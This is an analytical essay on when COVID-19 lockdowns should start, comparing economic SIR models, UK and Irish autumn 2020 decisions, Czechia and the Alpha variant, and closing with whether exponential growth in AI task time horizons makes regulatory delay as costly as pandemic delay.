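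If no vaccine or treatment is coming and hospitals never fill up, the best tax starts at 4.5% and climbs slowly to 72% in week 37. With this policy, average consumption falls by about 17% in the first year, compared with 4.7% without it, and about 200,000 fewer Americans die. The restrictions rise with infections because each infectious person does more harm when more people are infectious, and because the epidemic can end only through herd immunity.

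When the model includes the chance of a vaccine, which arrives after a year on average, severe restrictions now begin immediately, because people who avoid infection long enough may never catch the virus. In the fullest version of the model, which also includes treatments and overcrowded hospitals, the tax starts at 43% and peaks at 76% in week 32. Consumption falls by 22% in the first year, and about half a million fewer Americans die even if no vaccine or treatment ever arrives.

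Eichenbaum and colleagues also test what happens when the government starts restrictions late or ends them early. If it does nothing until infections peak in week 33, it then needs far harsher restrictions, and many more people die than if it had started on time. If it abandons the policy after 12 weeks, consumption jumps by about 17%, but infections surge and cause a second recession.

These results probably understate the harm from waiting, because the model's epidemic is very slow. With an R0 of only 1.45 and the model's other settings, infections double about once a month, whereas they doubled every three days in much of Europe. Eichenbaum and colleagues chose a low R0 because higher values gave implausibly large epidemics in their model. With an R0 of 2.95 and no policy, infections peak in week 13, so a government that raised restrictions gradually over 37 weeks would act too late.

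Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, also assume that people protect themselves but ignore the harm they do to others. Even without any policy, their model reproduces much of the fall in social activity in American data. The best policy still adds restrictions immediately and keeps them for a long time, but they are never extreme, and R never falls far below 1. This policy lowers the expected cost of the pandemic, counting deaths and lost social life, from $12,700 to $8,100 per person.

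Starting restrictions early makes sense here because people left to themselves become cautious too late. When one person in 10,000 is infected, going to a party carries almost no personal risk, so nearly everyone goes. But each infection at the party can start a chain that reaches hundreds of people. A moderate restriction at that stage prevents much of this harm.

### Stricter rules for older people

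The other models apply the same restrictions to everyone, although the disease was far more dangerous to old people. *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) divides people into young, middle-aged and old, and lets the planner set different restrictions for each group. The best policy in this model is a strict, long lockdown for the oldest group, which allows looser rules for everyone else.

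According to the abstract of an early version of the paper, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown* (2020), a uniform policy that costs 24.3% of GDP results in 1.83% mortality in the United States. A targeted policy with the same economic cost results in 0.71%, a difference of 2.7 million lives. Most of the gain from targeting comes from stricter rules for the oldest group, so the planner doesn't need to fine-tune the rules for everyone else.

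Targeting works only if it keeps the virus away from older people. Perrotta Berlin (2020) notes in *Optimally Targeted Lockdown* that the model allows for some failure by assuming 75% compliance. But infections in England's care homes kept rising even during a national lockdown, and looser rules for the young would have meant more infected staff. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their results are not a literal policy prescription.

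### Waiting until intensive care is full

Miclo, Spiro and Weibull (2020), in *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint*, make the clearest case for waiting. Their planner imposes as little restriction as possible while meeting a single medical requirement, that the number of infected people never exceeds what intensive care can handle. The planner doesn't assign a monetary value to deaths.

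Miclo and colleagues call the best policy in their model "filling the box", because it leaves no intensive care bed idle while restrictions are in force. The planner does nothing until intensive care is full, then suddenly imposes enough restrictions to hold R at exactly 1. The planner relaxes them gradually as more people become immune and ends them when the population reaches herd immunity. Slowing the epidemic any earlier would only postpone the moment when the beds fill.

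Under the Imperial modellers' assumptions, reaching herd immunity this way within Britain's intensive care capacity would take nearly three years, as it would have under the government's plan to lower the peak. In the paper's own illustration, hospitals can cope with 20% of the population infected at once, which makes the restrictions look much shorter.

The model also has no delay between infection and intensive care. In reality, infected people took long enough to reach hospital for admissions to rise eightfold after infections had stopped growing. To avoid running out of beds, a government would have to act when about one-eighth were full, as in London around 18 March 2020. Adjusted for the delay, even this policy would have locked London down about five days earlier than the government did.

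| Model | When restrictions start | How strict | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Two weeks after 1% are infected | 60% of people at home at the peak | About four months |
| Eichenbaum and colleagues, no vaccine | Lightly at first | Tax rises from 4.5% to 72% in week 37 | Eases as herd immunity approaches |
| Eichenbaum and colleagues, full version | At once | Tax starts at 43%, peaks at 76% in week 32 | Ends if a vaccine arrives |
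| Farboodi and colleagues | At once | Moderate, R never far below 1 | Long |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | – | Strict for the oldest, looser for others | Long for the oldest |
| Miclo and colleagues | When intensive care is full | R held at 1 | Until herd immunity |

### A measure that works only once

Some models favour waiting because they allow only one measure of fixed length. British officials feared that strong early restrictions would cause a second peak. Their fear was justified if a country can lock down only once, because an early lockdown leaves almost everyone susceptible.

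Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, look for the start date that gives the lowest peak. In their main example R0 is 3, people are infectious for 14 days on average and the measure lasts 28 days. Suppose that it stops all transmission. The number of infectious people falls by 86% over the 28 days, and nobody new catches the virus. The later peak is then

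30% − 0.86 × (share infected when the measure starts),

where 30% is the peak without any measure. Starting with almost nobody infected therefore achieves almost nothing. The best moment comes when the share already infected equals the later peak, at about 16%. Solving the model's equations for other start dates gives:

| Start of the 28-day measure | Infected at the start | Highest share infected at once | When that peak comes |
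|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks early | 3.3% | 27.2% | About 9 weeks after the best date |
| One week early | 7.8% | 23.3% | About 9 weeks after |
| Best date | 16.1% | 16.1% | At the start, and again about 10 weeks later |
| One week late | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1 week after |
| Two weeks late | 30.0% | 30.0% | 2 weeks after |
| No measure | – | 30.0% | 2 weeks after |

Acting a week early raises the peak by 7 percentage points and acting a week late raises it by 9, but the two peaks come at very different times. When a government acts a week late, infections are already at their peak, and it can do nothing to lower it. A government that acts a week early has about nine weeks before the peak to add hospital beds, find treatments or prepare another round of restrictions. Morris and colleagues conclude that there is room to correct the mistake only when a government acts too early. They also find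 that mild restrictions throughout the epidemic, enough to reduce R0 by 25%, make timing errors much less harmful because infections grow more slowly.

Locking down on the best date would also have been almost impossible. The share infected doubles from 8% to 16% in the week before it, and officials in March 2020 didn't know the number of infections to within a factor of two. Hospitals would have been overwhelmed even with a lockdown on that date. If 16% of the British population had been infectious at once, the Imperial assumptions imply that about 100,000 patients would have needed intensive care, 20 times the number of beds.

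A real government could also extend a lockdown or impose another one. Doing so would be expensive and unpopular, but having the option removes the main reason to save the lockdown for later.

### Waiting to learn more

The planners in these models know how fast the virus spreads and how many people it kills, but governments in March 2020 knew neither with any confidence. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether another week of evidence was worth waiting for. The alternative was to lock down immediately, keep collecting evidence and reopen if it was reassuring.

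Suppose a government will learn in a week whether the disease is serious enough to need a lockdown. For the serious case, the table uses Arnold's estimates of how long England needed to bring cases down, with and without the week's delay.

| Days of lockdown | Disease is serious | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lock down now | 35 | 7 |
| Wait a week | 69 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the disease is serious, locking down now means fewer days of lockdown on average than waiting when 7(1 − p) is less than 34p, which is true whenever p is above 17%. Above that threshold, waiting is the worse choice even if deaths are ignored.

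Counting deaths lowers the threshold further. On the Imperial estimate, waiting a week when the disease is serious leads to 23,000 more deaths in England. At Alvarez's value of a life, that loss is equivalent to about 0.8% of a year's output. If a lockdown cuts output by a quarter, this equals another 12 days of lockdown, and the threshold falls to 13%. Eichenbaum and colleagues value a life at $9.3 million, which lowers the threshold to about 5%.

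Arguably, no government would lift a lockdown after only a week. If a false alarm lasted three weeks, the threshold probability of a serious disease would rise to 38% without counting deaths, or 31% counting them at Alvarez's value. By mid-March, with Italian hospitals overwhelmed, the actual probability was much higher than either figure.

The threshold depends a lot on how fast infections are growing. If they double monthly, as in Eichenbaum's model, a week's wait adds only about four days of lockdown, and waiting is better unless p is above 64%, not counting deaths. In mid-March, SAGE assumed a doubling time of five to seven days. At six days, the threshold is 26%, so even a government that believed its advisers' slower figure had a good case for acting first.

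Policymakers might also learn very little in a week, because case figures lagged infections by more than a week. Miclo and colleagues point out that restrictions can distort the evidence, because nobody can observe how fast the virus would have spread without them. This objection is fair for the growth rate, but hospital data already showed how fast the epidemic had been growing. Doctors and researchers could study how deadly the disease was, or test random samples of people for antibodies, just as well during a lockdown.

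### The vaccine in hindsight

Whether early restrictions are worthwhile also depends on how long a country must manage the epidemic. In *Lockdown interventions in SIR models*, Cianfanelli, Parise and colleagues (2021) find that the best policy switches abruptly as the planning period gets longer. Over a short period, the best policy is to suppress the virus with a severe lockdown, but over a long one suppression costs too much, and it is better to steer the population to herd immunity.

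The UK approved a vaccine in December 2020, less than nine months after its first lockdown. The economists' models had allowed for a vaccine this soon. Alvarez's average wait of 18 months implies a 39% chance of one within nine months, and Eichenbaum's average of a year implies 53%. But both models overstate how quickly a vaccine would protect the population, since they assume that everyone is protected at once, whereas vaccinating a country took months.

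With a vaccine on the way, a low level of infection has a lasting benefit. While few people are immune, holding R at 1 requires about the same cut in contacts whether a country has 1,000 new infections a day or 3,800. Infections in England grew by that ratio in one week. Over nine months, 1,000 a day leads to about 270,000 infections, and 3,800 a day leads to just over a million. If 1% of infected people die, that is about 2,700 deaths compared with 10,300.

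Nobody in March 2020 knew that a vaccine would come so soon, and a government that suppressed the virus was partly betting on it. In Eichenbaum's simpler model, which leaves out treatments and crowded hospitals, severe restrictions from the start save about 100,000 American lives if no vaccine ever arrives. The gradual policy, designed for a world without a vaccine, saves about 200,000 with a recession of about the same size. But if a vaccine does arrive in time, people who are still susceptible can avoid infection, and there are many more of them under the early policy.

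## Autumn 2020: delay repeated with better data and spring's experience

The UK's first wave had almost ended by July 2020, but infections were rising again by the end of August. On 31 August Boris Johnson texted his scientific advisers that the government had "seen the wave coming for miles so we should be ready", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023* (2023). The UK's four governments each set their own restrictions that autumn. Their choices are easier to compare than those of Italy and Britain in March because they faced the same virus and had much the same scientific advice.

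On 21 September SAGE listed measures for England to consider immediately, including a circuit breaker, a short lockdown of fixed length. Johnson chose milder measures, and England locked down 45 days after SAGE's advice. Welsh ministers heard on 5 October that they needed further restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Northern Ireland started a four-week circuit breaker on 16 October, although its advisers had asked for six weeks. Scotland banned most visits to other people's homes in late September, closed pubs in its worst-affected areas in October and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

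| | Doubling time before the main restrictions | Main response | Infected in late October | Deaths per million, September to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 9 to 14 days | Lockdown from 5 November | 1 in 90 | about 480 |
| Wales | 17 days | Firebreak from 23 October | 1 in 110 | about 600 |
| Northern Ireland | about 9 days | Circuit breaker from 16 October | 1 in 75 | about 400 |
| Scotland | about 11 days | Ban on home visits, then local closures | 1 in 140 | about 380 |

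Advisers estimated the doubling times for England and Wales. Those for Northern Ireland and Scotland come from confirmed cases and are rougher. The infection figures come from a random survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and the death figures are official counts of people who died within 28 days of a positive test.

In these figures, the nations that acted sooner did not always do better. Wales locked down 13 days before England but had more deaths per capita. Northern Ireland was the first to impose a circuit breaker, yet it had the highest share of people infected at the end of October, probably because its outbreak had been growing fastest.

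### What officials knew by September

In March, SAGE had badly misjudged both the number of infections and how fast they were doubling. By September, the ONS was regularly testing people in a random sample of households, with or without symptoms. It estimated that about 1 in 500 people in England were infected in mid-September. REACT, a separate survey led by Imperial College London, also tested random samples.

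The surveys became useful almost at once, because the ordinary testing system ran into trouble in September. *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020) put the doubling time on 17 September at 10 to 20 days, possibly as short as 7, and warned that testing delays had made the estimate less certain than usual. A week later, *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020) put it at 9 to 14 days. Both surveys, which the testing problems did not affect, also showed infections rising rapidly, so ministers could no longer attribute the increase to more testing.

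They also knew that a lockdown could work in Britain, because R had fallen well below 1 during the spring lockdown. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett says that many of the spring's failings were repeated and calls this "inexcusable". Johnson partly conceded this in his evidence. He said the mistake in the spring was to misjudge where the country was on the epidemic curve, and that by September the government was in much less doubt about it.

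### The advice of 21 September

On 17 September, Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, suggested a two-week circuit breaker that would close bars and restaurants but keep schools open. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the lesson was to "go fast, go a bit harder than you think you need". Johnson asked how the circuit breaker would differ from a national lockdown and what would happen if it failed.

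Three days later Johnson heard from scientists with opposing views, including Carl Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. John Edmunds compared an immediate circuit breaker with a later one and showed that waiting would lead to far more cases. Johnson (2023) recalls in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* that he respected Edmunds but had always put him "at the gloomier end of the spectrum". He writes that the sceptics argued their case less strongly than he had expected and seemed to agree with SAGE when pressed. He still wanted to give the "rule of six", a week-old limit on the size of gatherings, time to work.

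*SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) records SAGE's advice of 21 September. Besides the circuit breaker, the shortlist included working from home, a ban on meeting other households inside homes, closing pubs, restaurants and gyms, and moving university teaching online. SAGE had high confidence that no single measure was likely to bring R below 1, and that acting sooner and more strictly would prevent more deaths. It also acknowledged that many of these measures would hurt poor people most, that the evidence on individual measures was generally weak, and that some restrictions would have to last all winter.

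On 22 September Johnson announced that pubs would close at 10 pm and asked people to work from home. According to the paper he had been given, most of the measures in this package were unlikely to bring R below 1. The public could not compare his decision with the advice until SAGE's minutes came out on 12 October. That day he introduced a system of regional tiers. BBC News' *Covid* reports that Chris Whitty, standing beside him, was not confident that the basic rules in the top tier would be enough.

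### Reasons for waiting

Johnson's strongest argument was that the virus had spread very unevenly. Parts of northern England had barely come out of restrictions since the spring, while Devon and Cornwall had few infections. Closing restaurants there because of an outbreak elsewhere seemed unfair and wasteful. He told the inquiry that even on 20 October Whitty had divided the country into areas where infections were flat, rising slowly or rising fast, and had still thought a regional approach was justified.

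Regional differences justify starting measures on different dates, but the dates should be closer together than a map of infections suggests. A region with an eighth of its neighbour's infections is only three doublings behind, which is six weeks at a doubling time of 14 days, and less if people travel between the two. SAGE had asked for both local and national measures and had warned against applying them in too small an area.

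Johnson also doubted that a short lockdown would have a lasting effect, and SAGE had said that the country might need another. He called a circuit breaker an "immensely difficult costly exercise" that fell hardest on the poorest, and pointed out that there was no vaccine to end the cycle of lockdowns. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, usually among the most cautious ministers, did not support a circuit breaker either. A circuit breaker would have done real harm, but so would the alternative, and if the milder measures failed, a later lockdown would have to start from more infections.

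Many Conservative MPs also opposed restrictions. About 40 voted against the 10 pm closing time on 13 October, more than 30 voted against the November lockdown, and more than 50 voted against the tiers that replaced it. They couldn't have blocked a circuit breaker, because Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, called for one on 13 October. But relying on opposition votes would have weakened Johnson within his party. It is hard to know how much this delayed the decision, and Johnson emphasised the regional argument in his evidence.

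### What a two-week break could achieve

The Welsh government's scientific advisers described the effect of a short lockdown in the Technical Advisory Group's *Fire Break* (2020), partly in SAGE's words. Two weeks of growth are replaced by two weeks of decline. If infections fall as fast as they had been rising, they take another two weeks to return to their starting level, so the epidemic is 28 days behind where it would have been. More generally, if infections grow at rate g and fall at rate d during a 14-day break, the time gained is

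14 × (1 + d/g) days.

On this formula, a break gains less time when growth is faster, although the paper says it gains more. If infections fall by 4% a day during the break, the gain is 28 days when they had been growing by 4% a day and about 20 days when they had been doubling every week. A break does prevent a larger share of infections when growth is faster, because it removes two weeks of steeper growth.

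One scientist objected, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, that a short lockdown might only delay a peak, because case numbers had risen much faster in the spring than they fell afterwards. This objection would have been decisive in March. At the spring rates of 21% daily growth and 4% daily decline, two weeks of lockdown would have undone only about three days of growth. In autumn, infections were growing slowly enough for two weeks of decline to undo many more days of growth.

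The benefit still depended on the date. Suppose England had 1,000 new infections on 21 September, doubling every 14 days, and that they halve during a two-week break. After it, they grow as before:

| | New infections on 5 November | Total from 21 September | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 9,300 | 167,000 | – |
| Break from 21 September | 2,300 | 47,000 | 72% |
| Break from 22 October | 2,300 | 120,000 | 28% |

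Both breaks leave England with the same number of new infections on 5 November, because each replaces two weeks of growth with two weeks of decline. The earlier break prevents more infections before that date, but it doesn't leave the country in a better position for the winter. The estimates for March are different because they changed the date of an entire response that ended the wave. A circuit breaker only gains time, so its longer-term value depends on how a government uses that time.

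The example may also overstate the effect of the break. Cummings wanted to keep schools open, as England did in its November lockdown, when Imperial estimated that R fell only to 0.88. At that R and a generation interval of 5.2 days, infections would fall by 29% in two weeks instead of 50%, and the gain would be 21 days.

In a mid-October paper, modellers including Matt Keeling and Graham Medley estimated that, in one scenario, a strict two-week break from 24 October could lower deaths by the end of the year from about 20,000 to about 12,000. The break would have postponed some of those deaths rather than prevented them. The inquiry is more cautious about the autumn than about March. It says that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown, or might have avoided it, but doesn't estimate how many deaths it would have prevented.

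### Slower growth made each week cheaper

By September people were working from home, wearing masks in shops and meeting fewer others than before the pandemic, which kept R much closer to 1 than it had been in March. At a doubling time of 14 days, infections grow by 41% in a week, whereas in the spring they grew 3.8-fold. Starting the whole response a week earlier therefore averts 29% of infections, compared with 74% in the spring.

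According to the ONS survey, the share of people infected in England rose from about 1 in 500 in mid-September to 1 in 90 at the end of October, a little under sixfold. The same increase would have taken nine days at March's growth rate.

A week of waiting also added less time in lockdown. If infections halve every two weeks under restrictions, undoing a week of autumn growth takes one week, compared with almost four in March. Ministers therefore had a better case than in the spring for trying milder measures first. But slow growth also made the decision easy to keep putting off, and the government let 45 days pass. Even 29% of the deaths in a wave that killed tens of thousands of people amounts to thousands of deaths.

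### Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland

In July, Wales had agreed on a set of warning indicators, called "circuit breakers", that were meant to prompt action but didn't commit ministers to any. Cases passed the first threshold, 40 per 100,000 people, on 17 September, and test positivity passed its 5% threshold ten days later. By mid-October there were 127 weekly cases per 100,000 people, and the Technical Advisory Group estimated that infections were growing by 4% a day. The firebreak began 36 days after cases passed the first threshold.

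Planning caused some of the later delay. According to the inquiry's account, reproduced by the local blogger Owl (2025) in *Covid Inquiry*, ministers heard on 5 October that they needed more restrictions but did not ask for modelling of a firebreak until 11 October. At 4% growth a day, infections would have doubled in the 18 days between the advice and the firebreak. The government timed the firebreak to include the school half-term holiday. In its 19 October announcement, *National coronavirus firebreak to be introduced in Wales on Friday* (2020), the Welsh Government promised a "short, sharp" measure to regain control.

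Cases fell after the firebreak but were back to about their earlier peak by early December. By the advisers' arithmetic, they should have returned to their 23 October level around 20 November. The rebound doesn't show that the firebreak failed, because it is roughly what happens after a two-week break if people go back to their earlier habits.

Hallett says Wales's autumn lockdown came too late to reduce R significantly. That seems to confuse R with the number of infections, since a lockdown cuts R by about as much whenever it starts. She also attributes Wales's high death rate to the failure of local restrictions and to ministers relaxing the rules faster than scientists advised, and these explanations are more convincing. After adjusting for age, Wales had the highest mortality of the four nations between August and December, so its older population can't explain the difference.

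The Welsh advisers thought the local restrictions had slowed the virus considerably. But people were following them less, and infections were arriving from north-west England, which had a much larger outbreak. Different rules on each side of the border may have made this worse. According to openDemocracy's *Firebreaks and face coverings*, Wales's chief medical officer told the inquiry that acting alone on timing had confused the public and may have been a mistake.

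In Northern Ireland, the parties sharing power extended the four-week circuit breaker by a week, let it lapse for a week and then restored it for two more. The country spent seven weeks under these restrictions, one more than its advisers had requested. The inquiry links the lapse to a 25% rise in cases, but most people who tested positive that week had caught the virus before the lapse began. The timing is therefore weak evidence that reopening caused this rise, though it may have added infections later.

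The inquiry credits Scotland's slower growth to strict local measures. That leaves out the nationwide ban on visiting other homes, which was on SAGE's shortlist and which Scotland announced the day after SAGE met. Northern Ireland brought in a similar ban at about the same time and still needed a circuit breaker, so the ban alone can't explain Scotland's slower growth. Scotland also closed pubs across its most populated region in early October, while England's were still open until 10 pm. Four countries with so many differences between them are too few to separate the effect of timing from that of the rules themselves.

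### An earlier lockdown with little effect

Kamiya, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating time-dependent contact*, tested the timing of lockdowns in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. They used daily hospital admissions to estimate how much contact people had in each week of the first year, compared with before the pandemic. They then simulated starting each of the three lockdowns seven or 14 days earlier, shifting all the later contact levels by the same amount, and counted admissions over 50 days.

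In most cases an earlier lockdown meant substantially fewer admissions. In autumn 2020, however, moving the second lockdown seven days earlier had no clear effect in either place, with an interval that included zero. Contact had already fallen to about 60% of its normal level in October, before the lockdown, and tended to rise during it.

The model's equations reduce the contacts of both infectious and susceptible people, so a contact level of 60% multiplies R by 0.6², or 0.36. If R0 was 2.8, the middle of the range that Kamiya and colleagues started from, R had fallen to almost exactly 1. Starting the lockdown a week earlier removes the week just before it from the epidemic, which barely changes anything if infections were level that week. The earlier start also brings forward the rise in contact during November.

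The Republic's government rejected advice on 4 October to impose its strictest restrictions, tried a milder set first, and imposed the strictest on 21 October. The Irish result suggests that waiting does little harm while lighter measures are working. This doesn't justify England's delay, because infections there kept growing under the lighter measures. The result also covers only the last week before the lockdown. If both sets of restrictions had come earlier, when infections were still growing quickly, the benefit would have been much larger.

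### Czechia's mild spring and severe autumn

In March 2020 Czechia closed its schools and shops and made masks compulsory outside the home before it recorded its first death. By the end of June it had counted about 350 deaths in a population of 10.7 million, and people in Prague celebrated with a dinner at a long table across the Charles Bridge.

The government was much slower when infections returned. In August the health ministry announced that masks would again be compulsory in many indoor places from September, then withdrew much of the plan within days. The prime minister, Andrej Babiš, admitted on 21 September that relaxing the rules so much had been a mistake. His government closed restaurants and most schools in mid-October and restricted movement the following week. Between early September and late October, confirmed cases rose from about 500 a day to about 12,000, doubling every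 12 days on average. By the end of the year, more than 11,000 people had died.

The country had the same hospitals and much the same population as in spring, so its early action then had clearly not depended on some lasting Czech advantage. One drawback of the spring success was low immunity. A survey found that fewer than 1% of Czechs had antibodies, while about 6% of adults in England did. With a generation interval of 5.2 days, 6% immunity would have roughly halved the growth in cases over those eight weeks, from 24-fold to about 12-fold. Two months of slow growth produced a disaster, and would have done so even with that protection.

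### Alpha and the return of fast growth

Johnson told the inquiry that his approach had a good chance of working, because infections in England were starting to fall by 22 November, but that the Alpha variant "really threw us off". Alpha, a more transmissible form of the virus, emerged in Kent in the autumn, and scientists identified it as a threat only in December.

A new variant can spread unnoticed while total daily infections are falling. Suppose restrictions hold R at 0.9 for the older virus, but a variant that makes up 5% of infections is 50% more transmissible, with an R of 1.35. Starting from 1,000 infections a day, the total falls to 780 over about three and a half weeks, while the variant's share rises from 50 a day to 200. A month later, the total has doubled to about 1,600 a day, without any loosening of restrictions or behaviour. A new wave could therefore already have been under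 way during the downturn that Johnson saw in November.

Kamiya and colleagues estimated Alpha's advantage in Ireland at 19%, while early English studies generally estimated 40% or more. At 19%, the variant's R in this example would be 1.07, and its cases would take more than seven weeks to double. The forecasts in December therefore depended as much on estimates of the advantage as those in March had on estimates of the doubling time.

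Alpha also made delay much more harmful. If the older virus has an R of 1.2 under a given set of restrictions, infections double every 20 days, and acting a week earlier averts 22% of them. A variant that is 50% more transmissible has an R of 1.8 under the same restrictions, so infections double every six days and acting a week earlier averts 55%.

All four UK governments kept their plans to relax restrictions over Christmas until 19 December. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that a more transmissible variant was "entirely foreseeable". Nobody could have predicted when one would appear, but governments could have prepared for it by keeping infections low and deciding in advance when they would cancel the Christmas plans.

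The island of Ireland shows how much behaviour still mattered. The Republic reopened restaurants and shops at the beginning of December, and contact there rose to about 90% of normal just before Christmas, while in Northern Ireland it peaked at about 75%. For a time the Republic had the highest infection rate per person in the world. Kamiya and colleagues estimate that by the end of February, Alpha had increased total hospital admissions since the start of the pandemic by 55% in the Republic and 38% in Northern Ireland. These figures assume that contact would have been the same without Alpha, but people might have been less careful if hospitals had been emptier.

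The UK began vaccinating on 8 December. An infection postponed by three or four weeks in September might still have happened later in the winter, but by late December the same postponement could give an older person time to be vaccinated. Acting late therefore led to deaths that a few more weeks of restrictions might have prevented.

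## Does exponential growth in AI capability penalise delay in the same way?

Some people who work on artificial intelligence think governments are in a similar position with AI to the one they were in with COVID-19 in February 2020. AI systems are improving exponentially on at least one widely used measure, while most of the public has barely noticed. On this view, a government that waits for obvious harm will respond far too late, as many did to the virus. People have made this comparison since the first wave of the pandemic, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

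### What the comparison claims

The most careful version of this argument comes from the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. A takeoff is the transition to very powerful AI. Under the definition she borrows, it is slow if world economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles within one. Krakovna argues that without better institutions, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. It would give governments time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem, but most governments wasted the same chances in the pandemic. They had seen SARS, but didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that spreads without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning, yet most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. People who wanted early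 action looked as if they were panicking.

Her argument depends little on speed. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 0.3% a week, and she says institutions can fail even when they have plenty of time.

In *This Changes Everything*, the columnist Klein (2023) expects AI to move too fast for people to deliberate, as COVID-19 did. He remembers the weeks when lockdowns were clearly coming and life went on as normal, in a passage that the blogger Jason Kottke quotes in *The Difficulty of Living in Exponential Time*. Policy could not keep pace with the virus, and Klein thinks some of the pandemic's political damage came from trying to keep up.

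In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the philosopher Will MacAskill said that anyone who took the growth in infections seriously in January and February 2020 could see, without being a genius, that the world was about to change dramatically. He wants people to reason about AI the same way, though he admits that superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, don't share many of his views.

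In February 2026, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) brought the comparison to a much larger audience. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, thinks the world is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. His evidence comes mostly from his own job, where he describes an app to an AI model, leaves for four hours and returns to find it finished. Two months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He recalled walking through San Francisco in a mask for hours early in 2020, watching people in crowded bars who had no idea what was coming. He said he had not had that feeling so acutely again until now.

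Altman thinks working on exponential growth prepared his colleagues to see the pandemic coming. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, agrees that people in technology understood the virus early because they see such curves everywhere, although he rejects Shumer's comparison of AI to Covid. Being right about the virus's growth is weak evidence of being right about AI's. Shumer and Altman also sell AI, so they benefit if the public thinks it is powerful. The best evidence for exponential growth in AI capability comes from other sources.

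### How fast the measured growth is

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. According to IEEE Spectrum, METR times people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at that rate. The tasks are mostly software work.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, close to METR's original estimate of seven months, and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI developer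 Anthropic are close to four months.

The newest estimates are the least reliable. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. It also described its June 2026 figures for a later OpenAI model as not robust. By early October, it did not appear to have published a time horizon for OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

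*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that the slope of the chart matters more than whether a model's true time horizon is 12 or 16 hours. Epidemiologists used the same reasoning when they estimated growth from confirmed cases, which missed most infections. But this method works only if the share of infections missed stays constant. METR is running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so its curve could bend even if the pace of progress stays the same, much as a change in testing can bend a curve of confirmed cases.

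### A week, and two years

The formula from the pandemic applies to any quantity that grows exponentially, and it gives very different answers here:

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in one week | Time to grow 3.8-fold | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, England, March 2020 | 3.6 days | 280% | 1 week | – |
| Time horizon, fastest estimate | 89 days | 5.6% | 5.6 months | about 290-fold |
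| Time horizon, recent estimates | 4 months | 4.1% | 7.7 months | 64-fold |
| Time horizon, original estimate | 7 months | 2.3% | 13.5 months | 11-fold |

At a four-month doubling time, a government that waits a week faces models with a time horizon about 4% longer. METR's correction of up to 20% equals more than five weeks of growth, so nobody could detect the effect of a single week. Time horizons would take nearly eight months to grow by the same factor as England's outbreak did in the week it lost.

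The reporting lag is also less dangerous for AI. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a quarter to a half in that time. At England's growth rate in March 2020, infections grew more than fivefold in nine days, which is how long a measure took to affect the hospital figures.

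But governments rarely regulate a technology in a week. In Britain, ten days passed between 13 March 2020, when the case for waiting collapsed, and the lockdown. The outbreak went through 2.8 doublings in that time, which would take AI capability about eleven months. A new law can easily take two years from proposal to enforcement, or six doublings at AI's recent rate. These figures are consistent with Klein's worry if he means ordinary legislation. The comparison with February 2020 fails if it means that every week counts, which is the kind of urgency most people who invoke it are trying to create.

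### A longer time horizon is not a harm

Twice as many infections lead to roughly twice as many deaths, but no such rule connects harm to an AI model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports METR's original result as AI getting "twice as good" every seven months, but a model that can do four-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as good, or twice as dangerous, as one that can do two-hour tasks. The growth is exponential partly because it is measured in hours. A scale that gave a model one point for each doubling would show the same progress as a straight line.

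AI capability also has to pass through institutions before it changes much. Pavón points out in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus did not need institutions to spread, while AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and inertia. Altman has conceded much of this, saying in a podcast interview quoted by Gizmodo that the economy has so much inertia that people like him had been "too ambitious on timelines", and that he was grateful for the inertia.

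A common argument is that AI capability builds up while people aren't using it. Sam Altman said in April that the models had already reached a new level and society hadn't digested it yet. This resembles the delay between infection and hospital admission, except that firms and regulators can still decide how to use a model that already exists. By contrast, someone infected on Monday may need a hospital bed two weeks later whatever the government does on Tuesday.

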